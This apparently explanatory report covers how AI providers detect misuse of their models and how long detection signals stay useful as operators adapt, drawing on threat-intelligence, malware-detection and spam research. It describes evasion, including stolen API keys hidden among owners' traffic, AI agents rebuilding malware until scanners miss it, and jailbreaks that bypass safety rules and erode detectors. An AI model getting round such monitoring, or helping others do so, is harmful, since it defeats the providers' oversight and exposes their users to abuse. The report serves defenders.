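# Which signals of AI misuse stay useful as adversaries adapt

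## How AI providers look for misuse, and what counts as a signal

Companies that run AI models, called providers here, sell access through their own apps and through a model API, which lets a customer's software send requests to a model and receive answers. Most customers want help with ordinary tasks like code or email, but a few want help breaking into a network or running a fake research institute. Providers search their own traffic for such customers and try to cut them off. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They fall into seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and illicit distillation, which means collecting a model's answers at scale, without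 permission, to train another model.

A signal is anything a provider can observe that is evidence for or against misuse, such as a payment card reported stolen or a month of requests that all concern one company's servers. Few signals are conclusive on their own, and they become less useful over time. An operator who loses an account has a reason to work out what gave it away and change that. Such a change is an adaptation. A signal's useful life is the time during which providers can still use it to find misuse with an acceptable rate of false alarms. Some signals have a much longer useful life than others, and this report is about which ones and why.

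### The path of one request

Suppose a customer's program asks a model for a script that logs in to a list of servers and reports which ones run out-of-date software. A system administrator doing routine work might want this script, and so might someone planning a break-in. The request is the same in both cases, so the provider has to look at its context to tell them apart.

Before a user sends a first prompt, an AI provider can compare the account's details with those of accounts it has already banned. Anthropic collects a name, email address and phone number at sign-up, and payment details from customers who buy something, according to its *Privacy Policy*. ConductAtlas' summary of the policy, *Automated Collection of Device and Location Data*, adds that Anthropic logs the device type, browser, device identifiers and a rough location inferred from the network address.

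A request arrives from an IP address, the number of the machine or relay that sent it, and carries an API key, a secret string that shows which customer to bill. Neither one identifies a person. Anthropic describes a French-speaking hacktivist who attacked European political parties for a month in 2026 using only stolen keys, and who mixed the traffic in with that of the keys' rightful owners. In the provider's records, the hacktivist's activity appears under the owners' accounts. OpenAI also uses IP addresses to control access to one restricted model, GPT-6 Cyber. Customers must set up a list of permitted addresses before they send any requests, according to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*.

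Many API customers are businesses with users of their own, so one account may have thousands of people behind it. In its developer guide, OpenAI recommends, but does not require, that these businesses attach a "safety identifier" to each request. This is a stable code for the end user, such as a scrambled form of their email address. Anthropic's developer documentation describes a similar optional field. If the business leaves the field empty, one user's misuse looks like misuse by the whole business.

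The prompt is another source of signals. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, runs classifiers over both prompts and answers. A classifier is a trained model that scores a request, answer or account for likely misuse, and Microsoft's assign each piece of harmful content a category and a severity level. The answer needs its own score because a vague prompt can draw out a detailed reply. If the model works as an agent, the exchange also contains tool calls, in which the model's output directs the customer's software to run a command or open a file, and the result goes back to the model. In the invented case, tool calls would show which servers the script contacted and what it found there, which is much more informative than the original sentence.

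Providers also look at timing and earlier requests. Microsoft's system scores how often harmful content appears in a customer's traffic, how severe it is, whether the trend is upward, and whether the conduct looks deliberate, as with repeated attempts to bypass a model's safety rules. Judging requests together in this way is called stateful detection, and it requires stored records. For customers with zero data retention, meaning the provider does not keep their prompts and answers, OpenAI adds checks on each request, which can trigger an error that cuts off an answer partway through. Microsoft lets approved customers opt out of storage and human review, though according to its guidance, detection may then be less accurate.

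A provider sees only activity on its own platform, so it cannot see what operators do with other companies' models or without AI. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes cases in which operators used several companies' models, and its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that they typically combine AI with websites and social media accounts. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that a Russian operation in Latin America used ChatGPT to help set up a fake research centre, but that much of what the centre published seems to have been original work by local employees who did not know whom they worked for.

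### What a provider does with a signal

As its mildest response, OpenAI may delay an answer while it runs further checks. If the answer fails them, the user sees no text. An organisation whose requests repeatedly score as high-risk gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days, the organisation loses access to the model. If it supplies safety identifiers, OpenAI can block the individual end user instead.

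At Microsoft, an AI model usually examines a sample of the flagged material first, and an employee reviews it if the automated review's confidence is too low. Microsoft then emails the customer and, unless the abuse is severe or recurring, gives them a chance to explain or fix the problem before any suspension. OpenAI also allows appeals under its cyber safeguards, because they sometimes flag legitimate security research.

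Providers can also ask customers to verify their identity. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* states that individuals may have to show a government photo ID and take a live selfie, and that organisations may have to give a legal name, address and registration number. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* describes occasional requests for a government ID. These checks give the provider a new signal and probably make new accounts more expensive for anyone who needs a steady supply.

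Finally, a provider can ban the accounts and share what it learned. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes how its investigators detect suspicious activity, look into it, attribute it to someone where the evidence allows, and ban the accounts. They then use the findings to update classifiers and policies, and share them with governments, partners and sometimes the public. Some of the first leads come from partners or public sources.

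These responses differ in how much they reveal. An operator who gets an error message or a ban learns that something gave them away, so a provider that responds this way may shorten the signal's useful life. Quiet monitoring reveals nothing, but the misuse continues.

### Signatures and behavioural signals

A signature matches one fixed thing, such as a string, a file hash, an email address or an account. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes how the company banned a group of ChatGPT accounts whose activity overlapped with that of known hacking groups. At least one of the accounts was registered with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages. Searching for that address is easy and will hardly ever flag an innocent person, but it stops working as soon as the operator signs up with a different one.

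A behavioural signal comes from what a user does over many requests. For example, in a Russian espionage operation that Anthropic tracks as GTG-20006, AI agents watched whether security products detected the operation's malware, and if so, rebuilt it until the products no longer detected it. A provider can look for this cycle without knowing any particular address or file name. The cycle will continue even if the operator replaces every account, as long as the operator wants malware that escapes detection. But the signal is ambiguous, because people whose job is to test security products may do something similar.

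A signal's usefulness also depends on the question it is used to answer. *On the Misuse of Indicators* (2013), by the security blogger David Bianco, distinguishes detecting an attack from identifying who is behind it. Bianco's example was a Chinese service that handed out web addresses. On most networks Bianco had monitored, any traffic to the service was highly suspicious, so it was a good signal for detection. But probably hundreds of groups used the service at once, so it was nearly useless for telling them apart. The same distinction matters on AI platforms. Anthropic's investigators no longer treat an attack's sophistication as a reliable guide to who is behind it, because lone operators with AI now run campaigns that until recently took a skilled team.

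### The Pyramid of Pain

Many signals fall between a signature and a behavioural signal. A fuzzy hash, for example, is a file fingerprint that changes only slightly when the file changes slightly, so it still matches edited copies of a program. A classifier's score for a single prompt doesn't depend on matching a fixed string, but it is based on only one request.

Bianco had already proposed a way to rank indicators of compromise, the published traces of an attack that defenders search for, in March 2013. The security company Mandiant had just published a large report on a Chinese hacking group, and Bianco noticed that defenders were busy with its long list of domain names and said much less about its data on how the group's tools behaved. Bianco's ranking, the Pyramid of Pain, orders indicators by how much it hurts an attacker when defenders can find and block them. *Indicators of Compromise*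 (Paine and colleagues, 2023), an Internet Engineering Task Force document also known as RFC 9424, uses a version with six levels. From top to bottom, the levels are as follows.

| Level | What defenders look for | What an attacker must do to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Tactics, techniques and procedures | The way the attacker works, whatever the software | Learn a new way of working |
| Tools | A program, including altered versions of it | Find or write a replacement and learn to use it |
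| Network and host artefacts | Traces a tool leaves, such as an odd label in its web requests | Work out what gave the tool away and reconfigure it |
| Domain names | A web address the attacker uses | Register, pay for and host a new one |
| IP addresses | The network address of a machine | Switch to another machine or relay |
| File hashes | A number computed from a file's exact contents | Change a single bit of the file |

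Paine and colleagues add to the ranking the claim that indicators that are painful for adversaries to change last longer but are less precise. A file hash produces effectively no false alarms, while the label that a hacking tool sends with its web requests may be identical to the one that legitimate software sends. They recommend combining indicators, because two vague ones that occur together can be convincing even when neither is convincing alone.

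All of this is plausible, but it rests mostly on experience rather than measurement. Paine and colleagues call for research into how pain, fragility and precision trade off. They also note that in a large public collection of indicators, each level has fewer entries than the one below it, except that domain names don't fit the pattern. They suggest this is because some malware generates domain names automatically, and because attackers who imitate real organisations keep needing new ones.

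An indicator that is easy to change can still stay useful, because the attacker may not bother to change it. Paine and colleagues report that ordinary shared indicators were still an effective tool against APT33, a group that industry analysts believe works for a state. One of the criminals in Anthropic's 2026 report harvested credentials on an industrial scale and left the address of their own staging server exposed.

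The ranking may not carry over unchanged to AI platforms, for two reasons. First, the pyramid assumes that rebuilding a tool takes an attacker time and skill, but GTG-20006 had handed that work to AI agents. Anthropic concludes that capable attackers can now, at least in theory, get round detections faster than defenders can write them. Second, providers have an advantage over network defenders, who can't control how easily an attacker gets a new IP address. A provider sets its own terms for opening an account, so it can make a low-level item hard to replace by requiring a passport. The pyramid is best treated as a hypothesis to test against the evidence on each kind of signal.

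### Coverage, precision and the two ways a signal fails

Suppose a provider tests a signal on 100,000 accounts, 100 of which belong to people who misuse the model. The signal flags 250 accounts, of which 80 belong to people who misuse the model and 170 belong to innocent users.

Coverage, also called recall, is the share of misusing accounts that the signal flags, which in this example is 80 of 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are real misuse, here 80 of 250, or 32%. The false positive rate is the share of innocent accounts that the signal flags, here 170 of 99,900, or about 0.17%. Because misuse is rare, a signal can flag fewer than 2 in every 1,000 innocent accounts and still be wrong about two thirds of the accounts it flags.

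A signal can fail because adversaries stop showing it. If most of the 100 operators learn what gives them away and the signal now catches only 10 of them, coverage falls from 80% to 10%. The signal still flags the 170 innocent accounts, so precision drops to under 6%.

A signal can also fail because innocent users start showing it. Suppose the operators change nothing, but a popular new product leads 1,520 innocent accounts to behave in the way the signal looks for. Coverage is still 80%, but precision falls to 5%, and reviewers now face 1,600 flagged accounts instead of 250. IP addresses have been losing precision in this way for years. Paine and colleagues note that cloud services, VPNs and the sharing of one address among many customers put more and more systems behind each address, which makes an address less informative about any one of them. The same services let an attacker change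 address almost for free, so this signal is losing coverage as well as precision.

Precision, the share of flags that turn out to be right, ends up at about the same level in both cases. A provider that tracks only precision will see that something has gone wrong but may not know which case it is dealing with. Coverage would distinguish the two cases, but to compute it the provider must know about the misuse it missed.

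### What threat reports can and cannot show

Much of the public evidence about misuse of AI comes from reports that providers publish about operations they have shut down. Anthropic published reports in March, August and November 2025 and in September 2026. OpenAI's series covers the two and a half years up to *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* of 8 October 2026. The reports are valuable because only the providers can see the prompts. They show what real operators asked for, sometimes how long they kept asking, and occasionally what gave them away.

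The main limit of these reports is selection. An operation appears only if it is caught and the company then chooses to publish it, so in the example above, a report would describe some of the 80 and none of the other 20. Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones it had found. Counting cases across reports therefore can't show whether one kind of misuse is growing or which kind of signal catches the most. Careless operators are probably over-represented, while the operators one would most like to know about, those who adapted well enough to escape notice, are missing altogether.

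Providers also have a reason to leave out how they found a case, because anyone can read a public report, including the people they are looking for. In the experience of Paine and colleagues, network defenders similarly censor themselves more as the group they share information with grows larger and less trusted.

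## How the useful life of a signal is measured

AI providers have reasons not to disclose how they detect misuse, so most of the evidence on how long signals last comes from network security, where defenders have shared dated lists of indicators of compromise for years. These indicators are easy to study because an attacker's IP address or file hash either appears in a network's logs on a given day or doesn't. The numbers may not carry over to AI platforms, but the methods and the mistakes people make in applying them do.

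### Survival curves and half-life

Suppose defenders learn of 1,000 IP addresses that attackers started using today, and check each day how many are still in use. A graph of the share still in use against days elapsed is a survival curve. It starts at 100% and can only go down. The half-life is the time it takes to reach 50%.

The simplest assumption is a constant rate of loss, which means that attackers are equally likely to abandon an address tomorrow whether they have used it for a day or a year. If the half-life is h days, the share still in use after t days is then

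S(t) = (1/2)^(t/h)

With a half-life of 7 days, 50% of the addresses are still active after one week and 25% after two. After 30 days the share is (1/2)^(30/7), or about 5%, which is 51 of the original 1,000.

The rate is often not constant, because some attackers change addresses more often than others. Suppose instead that 600 of the addresses belong to attackers who move often and have a half-life of 3 days, while the other 400 belong to attackers who rarely move and have a half-life of 60 days. After a week, 49% are still in use, so the overall half-life is almost the same as before. But after 30 days, 28% are still in use, more than five times as many as the constant-rate formula predicts, and nearly all of them belong to the attackers who rarely move. A defender who knew only the overall half-life might delete the whole list after a month, including the addresses that last longest.

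The rate can also change as an indicator ages. An attacker has little reason to abandon a new attack address in its first hours, when few defenders know about it, but has more reason as word spreads. Paine and colleagues point out that some indicators expire for reasons unrelated to attack or defence, such as when an outside service that the attacker relied on goes offline. On an AI platform, the provider itself causes many indicators to expire. If it bans 500 accounts in an afternoon, the survival curve for their email addresses drops sharply, but the drop reflects how quickly the provider acted rather than how quickly the operators adapted.

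### First and last sightings

Defenders track an indicator through sightings, which are matches between the indicator and something in their logs. The last sighting may not mark the end of the indicator's life, because defenders can't see when an attacker decides to give up an address.

Useful life is hard to measure because sightings are rare and come in bursts. Tostes, Ventura and colleagues (2023), in *Learning When to Say Goodbye*, studied the logs of a company with more than 300,000 employees. Of about 14 million indicators, only 5,789 ever matched anything. Those produced 892,240 sightings, but on average each had sightings on fewer than three separate days. The first sighting came an average of 83 days after the indicator was created, and for some indicators it took more than a year. A month without sightings is therefore weak evidence that an indicator is no longer useful. Indicators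 that are still active when a study ends also have lifetimes of unknown length, and leaving them out or treating their lifetimes as over makes lifetimes look shorter than they are.

Tostes and colleagues treated an indicator's useful life as a question of cost. A company sets a timer for each indicator and stops looking for it when the timer runs out. For indicators taken from emails, a 38-day timer caught 90% of sightings at about a twentieth of the cost of monitoring for the full 724 days of the data. The best timer depends on how much a missed sighting costs. If it costs 10,000 times as much as monitoring one indicator for a day, the best timer is 248 days. If it costs less than 2,152 times as much, monitoring isn't worth it. So two defenders with identical data could reasonably disagree about when an indicator's useful life is over.

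The choice of start date also makes a large difference to a survival curve, which can count from a software flaw's disclosure, the attacker's first use of an address or the day a supplier listed it. Kodituwakku, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Temporal Dynamics of Cyber Threat Intelligence*, used 16 suppliers of threat intelligence to track indicators connected with six serious software flaws from 2023. For a flaw in the file-transfer program MOVEit, the first indicators appeared 30 days after the flaw became public, and suppliers listed 149 IP addresses over the next 46 days. A defender who loaded only the first batch would have had 44% of them.

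### The MISP decay score

Defenders have to decide what to do with old indicators even when they lack good data on lifetimes. MISP is an open-source platform on which organisations share indicators, and some of the detection systems it feeds can hold only a limited number. Iklody, Wagener and colleagues (2018), in *Decaying Indicators of Compromise*, proposed a score that falls as an indicator ages, so that users can drop it below some threshold. Mokaddem, Wagener and colleagues (2019), in *Taxonomy driven indicator scoring in MISP threat intelligence platforms*, give the same formula:

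score = base × (1 − (t/τ)^(1/δ))

The base is a number from 0 to 100 that reflects how far the user trusts the source and the labels attached to the indicator. The time since the last sighting is t, so a new sighting resets the score to its base. The score reaches zero when t reaches τ. The decay speed, δ, sets the shape of the curve. If δ is below 1, the score falls slowly at first and then faster, and if δ is above 1, most of the loss comes early. Iklody and colleagues rejected exponential decay, the constant-rate curve described above, because it can't start slowly and speed up, and because users can't set its end date separately from its speed.

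The paper's example is the IP address of a hacked web server, with a base of 80 and a τ of 7 days. It sets τ to 7 days because it assumes the internet provider gives the server's owner a week to fix it. The scores for two decay speeds are as follows.

| Days since last sighting | Score with δ = 0.55 | Score with δ = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 80 |
| 1 | 78 | 53 |
| 2 | 72 | 40 |
| 4 | 51 | 21 |
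| 6 | 20 | 7 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 |

Both papers set δ to 0.55 in this example and state that the score halves after 48 hours, but with that δ the score is still 72. Halving in that time takes a δ of about 1.8. Since 1/1.8 is about 0.55, the papers probably give the exponent in place of δ. The error matters because the two values reflect opposite beliefs about attackers. Both papers argue that an IP address should lose value slowly in the first hours, while the attacker is probably still active, and faster once many defenders have blocked it. A δ of 0.55 gives that shape, while halving within 48 hours requires a score that falls quickly at first and more slowly later.

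Mokaddem and colleagues also fitted the formula to 583,783 phishing web addresses, which were sighted about 93 million times between May 2017 and May 2018. Most of the addresses lasted less than a week, so they set τ to 5 days and chose δ so that the score would halve after 3 days. (They report a δ of about 1.3, seemingly because of the same error as before. The correct value is about 0.74.) When they simulated a detection system that used the score to decide which addresses to drop, about 60% of removals were correct and 40% were premature. They had treated long-lived addresses as outliers when choosing τ, which probably explains some of the premature removals. This is the problem of mixed lifetimes again, since a curve fitted to mostly short-lived addresses drops the long-lived ones too early.

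### Do attackers leave when defenders publish?

The Pyramid of Pain assumes that defenders hurt attackers by finding and blocking what the attackers use. US officials make a similar argument for publishing indicators, which they describe as "imposing costs". If this is right, attackers should abandon an address after it appears in a threat feed, and sightings of it should stop.

*Can IOCs Impose Cost?* (Bouwman, Ethembabaoglu and colleagues, 2025) examined when indicators from two leading commercial vendors' feeds appeared in network traffic. During the study, one vendor published 12 million indicators and the other 224 million. A partner organisation matched these against 356 days of traffic records from several government networks, from September 2023 to September 2024. Because the partner had stored the records, it could search for an indicator's activity before anyone had published it,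 which earlier studies had not done systematically. The main analysis covers the 50 days before and the 50 days after each indicator first appeared in a feed.

In that window, 248,261 indicators had at least one sighting. Of these, 81% had no sighting after publication, and only 1.2% had all their sightings after it. The median last sighting came 27 days before publication, so the attacker had apparently already gone by the time customers received a typical indicator.

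Bouwman and colleagues then compared sightings of each indicator before and after publication, allowing for trends common to all indicators. The chance of a sighting on a given day was 3.2 percentage points lower after publication. Publication explained 8.2% of the variance in whether an indicator had a sighting (their regression table gives 8.1%), which they call small but meaningful.

The timing of the 3.2-point fall suggests that publication did not drive attackers away. If attackers were reacting to exposure, last sightings should cluster on publication day and shortly after. But for the vendor that supplied nearly all the sighted indicators, activity peaked about 30 days before publication and was already declining when the indicators came out. During such a decline, a before-and-after comparison will find a drop whatever date is used to divide the two periods. Selection also affects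 the comparison. Vendors list an address when somebody has seen it used maliciously, so activity before publication is close to certain, unlike activity afterwards. The simplest reading is that this vendor published late, perhaps because it spent the time checking indicators to avoid sending customers a flood of false alarms.

That doesn't quite rule out the possibility that attackers leave because they have been exposed. The vendor's own data include the dates when free public blocklists listed its indicators, which were also around 30 days earlier, and some attackers may have left because of that first exposure. Bouwman and colleagues also suggest that attackers may expect exposure sooner or later and replace their addresses on a schedule, whether or not anyone has noticed them. In that case, the general practice of publishing indicators does make more work for attackers, although no single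 publication has much effect.

The 81% figure also depends on how far back one looks. Among the 87,339 indicators with sightings within 10 days of publication, about two thirds had a sighting on publication day or later, because the narrower window excludes indicators last seen weeks earlier. The result mostly describes IP addresses, which made up 99% of the indicators in the main analysis. There were only 92 new domain names, but their median last sighting came 28 days after publication, so some attackers kept using a domain for weeks after its exposure.

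Nobody confirmed that the sightings were attacks, either. A match might be an employee's harmless visit to a server that an attacker had once used. Bouwman and colleagues argue that false matches should not cluster around the publication date, so they add noise without creating a pattern. This is reasonable for the overall timing, but one stray match can become a single indicator's "last sighting" and add weeks to its measured lifetime.

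The results also conflict with those of Tostes and colleagues, who found that only 9% of sighted indicators appeared before their creation date, compared with about 99% here. Bouwman and colleagues note that Tostes and colleagues don't specify how long the company kept its logs. A company that stores only a few days of logs can't tell that an attacker was active last month, so its indicators will seem fresh.

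### How an indicator reaches defenders

An indicator reaches different defenders at different times and never reaches some of them, although the discussion so far treats publication as a single date. Galloway, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Actively Understanding the Dynamics and Risks of the Threat Intelligence Ecosystem*, traced this process with harmless programs designed to look suspicious. Whenever a security company ran one, the program contacted a unique web address that the researchers controlled. They could therefore see when somebody ran the program and whether a second company had obtained a copy or only the address.

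Of the 30 security companies that received the programs, two thirds ran them, but only 17% passed on what they extracted, and just two helped get a malicious-looking domain taken down. Extraction usually took seconds, but sharing often took hours or days. Four companies did much of the sharing, and most of the others received information without passing any on. Web addresses were shared much more widely than the programs themselves.

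An attacker's address can be useless against one network and still work against another. A survival curve built from one company's logs therefore partly reflects that company's place in the chain. Attackers study the chain too. Over 90 days in early 2025, Galloway and colleagues found more than 800 files containing addresses specific to security companies' test environments, which suggests that the files' makers were trying to detect when a defender was watching.

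An AI provider that finds a bad account can act on its own platform immediately. Delays in sharing information matter when the provider relies on an outside tip or passes an indicator to another provider.

### Do file hashes outlive domain names?

Nathaniel Jakusz's *Adversary-Aware IOC Retention* (SANS Institute, 2025) reports that file hashes were the longest-lived indicators for three state-linked hacking groups, although their place at the bottom of the Pyramid of Pain would suggest the shortest lives.

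| Group | Sample | Life of domains | Life of file hashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| APT10 (China) | 30 domains, 66 hashes | Mean 591 days | Mean 3,140 days |
| APT38 (North Korea) | 30 domains, 36 hashes | Mean 403 days | Mean 601 days |
| APT29 (Russia) | 91 domains, 80 hashes | Median 40 days | Longer than its domains |

Jakusz left out IP addresses because they changed too quickly to give a meaningful result. Jakusz proposes adding a factor for each group to the MISP score, so that defenders keep APT10's hashes for years and drop APT29's domains within weeks. The factor reduces the score of an 18-day-old APT29 domain from 64 to about 3.

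The hash figures are hard to trust as a measure of how long attackers used the files. Jakusz measured a hash's life as the time between the first and last upload of the file to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products. But anybody can upload a file, including a researcher testing a new detector or a company checking an old backup. The APT10 files came from a campaign that ran from 2014 to 2018, five years at most, but their mean life is 3,140 days, or more than eight and a half years. Somebody was still uploading these files long after the campaign ended, and there is no reason to think it was APT10 or its victims.

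The comparison between the groups has a similar weakness. APT10's indicators had about a decade to collect uploads, while APT29's, from campaigns in 2023 and 2024, had only a couple of years. Jakusz also kept only indicators that at least ten security vendors had flagged, which favours well-known files that people are likely to keep studying. APT10 and APT38 have only 30 domains each, so a few old ones can change the mean a lot. The short life of APT29's domains is more believable, since their median of 40 days is far shorter than the dates would allow. However, Jakusz took domain lifetimes from historical internet records, which don't directly show use by the attacker either.

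Tostes and colleagues provide some independent support. In one company's traffic, they found longer gaps between sightings of hashes than of IP addresses. Long gaps could mean that hashes last longer, or just that they appear less often.

Part of the disagreement with the pyramid is about what "life" means. A hash identifies the same malicious file forever, whereas an IP address may pass to an innocent customer next week. In that sense hashes do last longer, and a defender who keeps one for ten years will hardly ever accuse anybody wrongly. But the pyramid ranks indicators by how easily attackers can stop using them, and a hash that stays accurate for a decade may catch nobody after the first week. Jakusz's data give good reason to doubt that one retention period suits every kind of indicator and every group, but they don't overturn the ranking.

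### How trained detectors age

A classifier gradually makes more mistakes as the people it is meant to detect change their methods and ordinary users change their habits. To measure this decline, researchers train a classifier on old data and then test it, without retraining, on data from later and later periods.

Much published work on malware detection ignored the dates of its samples. Researchers pooled samples from several years, shuffled them, trained on most of the pool and tested on the rest. The detector was therefore trained on relatives of the malware it was tested on, including some that did not yet exist when the test samples appeared. *TESSERACT* (2018), a study of Android malware presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2019, sets out three rules to prevent this. Every training sample must be older than every test sample. The malicious and harmless samples in each test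 period must come from the same dates, or the detector may learn to tell old apps from new ones instead. And the test data must contain a realistic share of malware, which for Android apps was about 10%.

The rules have a large effect on measured performance. The study uses the F1 score, which combines precision and coverage into a number from 0 to 1. One well-known detector scored 0.91 under shuffled testing and 0.58 when the test kept the dates in order, and another fell from 0.83 to 0.32. The third rule matters just as much. With the dates in order, one version of the first detector scored 0.45 when 10% of the test apps were malware and 0.94 when 90% were. The detector was the same in both tests, but the second gave it fewer innocent apps to flag by mistake. Misuse of AI models probably involves far fewer than 10% of accounts, so a provider that tests a classifier on equal numbers of good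 and bad prompts could badly overestimate how well it will perform in use.

*TESSERACT* introduces a measure called area under time to compare detectors that decline at different speeds. It averages the scores in each pair of neighbouring periods, then averages the results. A detector that scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 in three successive months gets (0.8 + 0.6)/2, or 0.7. One that never declines keeps its starting score. This is more informative than a single figure for the whole test, but a detector that declines steadily can get the same result as one that works well until it suddenly fails.

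In the extended version of *TESSERACT*, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) repeated the exercise with 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018. They trained on the first year and tested on the other four. One detector scored 0.85 under shuffled testing and 0.47 in time order. A second detector, based on deep learning, scored 0.84 and 0.36. These gaps measure how much shuffling inflates a detector's score, not how fast the detector declines from one year to the next.

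Later work gives a better idea of how fast detectors decline, and the speed varies a lot. In *Moirae* (2026), an Android detector trained on samples from 2011 to 2016 was 92% accurate on apps from 2017 and 62% accurate on apps from 2021. *AsmRAG* (2026) reports a milder decline for an older malware detector, whose F1 score fell from 0.948 to 0.905 between the first and last quarters of a test set covering June 2023 to December 2024. These results come from different data and different measures, so they don't establish a general rate of ageing. The choice of cut-off date can also affect the result. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (2025) warns that a single split between past and future may be a lucky one, and recommends repeating the test with a window that moves forward through the data.

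*Moirae* is a system of AI agents that judges apps without any training on labelled samples, and its accuracy stayed between roughly 87% and 92% for all five years. This stability may come from examining what an app does rather than its surface features. But if the underlying models were trained on text written after 2021, that text may have described some of the malware in the test, which would unintentionally break the first rule. Accuracy is also an incomplete measure here, because *Moirae*'s coverage was down to about 77% in 2021.

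### Measuring lifetimes on an AI platform

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) applied time-ordered testing to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model to bypass its safety rules. They assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 ordinary requests dated from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month and did not update it afterwards. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months.

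The detector became outdated slowly compared with an IP address. Piet and colleagues retrained it every week on its own classifications, without new human labels, which cut the miss rate from 4% to 0.3% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Retraining like this works only while new jailbreaks resemble old ones, because the detector has to recognise most of them before it can learn from them. To catch entirely new kinds, they built a second detector, which checks whether a suspicious prompt can make a model answer questions already known to be harmful. It missed more jailbreaks overall but caught some that the first detector had missed.

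The figures are probably optimistic for a provider facing determined adversaries. Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or try to evade it, so the rise to 5.5% shows drift rather than adaptation. They also had no access to a provider's traffic. Many of their jailbreaks came from a public website, where they sampled them in proportion to their popularity with users. Someone running a serious operation may write their own jailbreaks instead of copying popular ones. The data are three years old, but *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) still cites this work as its evidence that jailbreak detectors degrade as attacks change.

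It is unclear whether any AI provider has published comparable lifetimes for its own signals. A provider could work them out, since it knows when an account opened, when it showed a signal and when it was banned. If the provider has kept old records, it can also check them for a new signal, as Bouwman and colleagues did with network logs. It could plot a separate curve for each kind of signal, counting from the date it first acted on that signal, which is when operators first had a chance to learn from its response.

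A provider would need an experiment to separate adaptation from ordinary turnover. Bouwman and colleagues point out that the best way to test the effect of publishing indicators would be to release some and withhold others at random, but that withholding them raises ethical problems. A provider that left known offenders alone as a control group would face the same objection. Varying the delay before a ban by a few days, for low-severity cases only, might be easier to defend.

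Even then, the provider would be measuring only the operators it can still recognise. Someone who returns with new accounts and no longer shows the signal looks the same in the records as someone who gave up.

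## What spam and fraud research shows about adaptation

Spammers were changing their methods to get past filters long before companies sold access to language models. They are also easier to study than hackers because anyone with an email address receives spam. Researchers can collect years of it, including messages that filters missed, and see which tricks spammers dropped and when. Outsiders see less of the fraud on websites, but researchers at Facebook and Google have described some of what those companies saw.

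### The adaptation cycle

The cycle starts when a defender acts on a signal, for example by blocking a message or banning an account. The adversary has to notice, which may take a while if the only symptom is a drop in sales, and then find the cause. A banned account might have been detected through its network address, payment card or request history. Once the adversary has a guess, they make the easiest change that seems to work. The signal then catches less, so the defender retrains a classifier on recent examples or looks for a new signal, and the cycle repeats.

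Stein, Chen and Mangla (2011), in *Facebook Immune System*, divide the cycle into four phases. During Attack, nobody has detected the operation. During Detect, the defender knows about it but is still preparing a response. During Defense, the response works and the attacker hasn't yet noticed. During Mutate, the attacker looks for a way round the response. The attacker does most of the damage during Attack and Detect, so the defender tries to shorten those phases and lengthen the other two.

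Stein and colleagues describe a phishing campaign that sent messages with predictable subject lines from hijacked accounts to hundreds of each victim's friends. When Facebook filtered the text, the attackers broke it up with punctuation, HTML tags and images, and spread the messages over more channels. Facebook then used users' spam reports, features of the senders' IP addresses, and the odd formatting itself, which few honest people use. The IP features forced the attackers to send through proxies and botnets, which are networks of infected computers. This ended the campaign, but it also left attackers with better infrastructure. Stein and colleagues add that similar attacks happen all the time and that phishers now use proxies and botnets to log in to the accounts they have stolen.

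In March 2011, Facebook's system made 25 billion automatic checks a day and kept the delay under 50 milliseconds when a user was waiting for the result. But in one phishing attack that the paper plots hour by hour, Facebook didn't detect the attack until hour 8. By then the volume had grown, because each stolen account sent messages that helped to steal more. The volume fell as Facebook returned the accounts to their owners. This is a single case chosen by Facebook's own staff, so it doesn't show how quickly the company usually responded.

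Stein and colleagues argue that speed can matter more than either precision or coverage. They would rather accept a 2% false positive rate today, while an attack affects 1,000 users, than a 1% rate tomorrow, when it affects 100,000. This argument is strongest for attacks that spread from victim to victim. Most misuse of a model API doesn't spread this way, so a provider probably loses less by waiting a day for a better classifier. But Stein and colleagues also give a reason for speed that does apply to API misuse. Attacks keep changing, so the examples used to train a classifier go out of date while the defender is still improving it.

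### When a ban makes an account unprofitable

Suppose, as an invented example, that an account costs an operator $5 and earns $2 a day until the provider bans it. The operator's profit on an account that lasts d days is

profit = 2d − 5

The operator loses $3 if banned after one day, breaks even at two and a half days, and makes $15 if banned after ten. If the provider can't ban accounts in under three days, it can still make the business unprofitable by making accounts harder to replace.

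| Cost of a new account | Ban after 1 day | Ban after 3 days | Ban after 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1 profit | $5 profit | $19 profit |
| $5 | $3 loss | $1 profit | $15 profit |
| $20 | $18 loss | $14 loss | Breaks even |

A provider would have to ban $1 accounts within twelve hours, but would have ten days to ban $20 accounts. A provider that halves its detection time gains nothing if the price of accounts also halves.

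The average speed of detection can also be misleading. Suppose accounts cost $5 each and earn the operator $2 a day. The provider bans 80% of them after one day, but the other 20% don't show the signal and last ten days. The operator loses $3 on each account banned after one day and makes $15 on each of the others, for an average profit of 60 cents per account. The business is therefore still worth running, even though the provider bans most accounts quickly. To make it unprofitable, the provider would have to ban more than five in six accounts after one day.

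Stein and colleagues apply the same logic to fake accounts on Facebook. A fake account's value depends on what it does over its lifetime, so catching it early reduces what an attacker can sensibly spend on making more. They found that attackers took more care of hijacked accounts than of fake ones, because a hijacked account already has friends and a history.

The example assumes the operator wants money and earns it at a steady rate. An intelligence service may keep replacing accounts at a loss for as long as it wants the information.

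### The price of changing each feature

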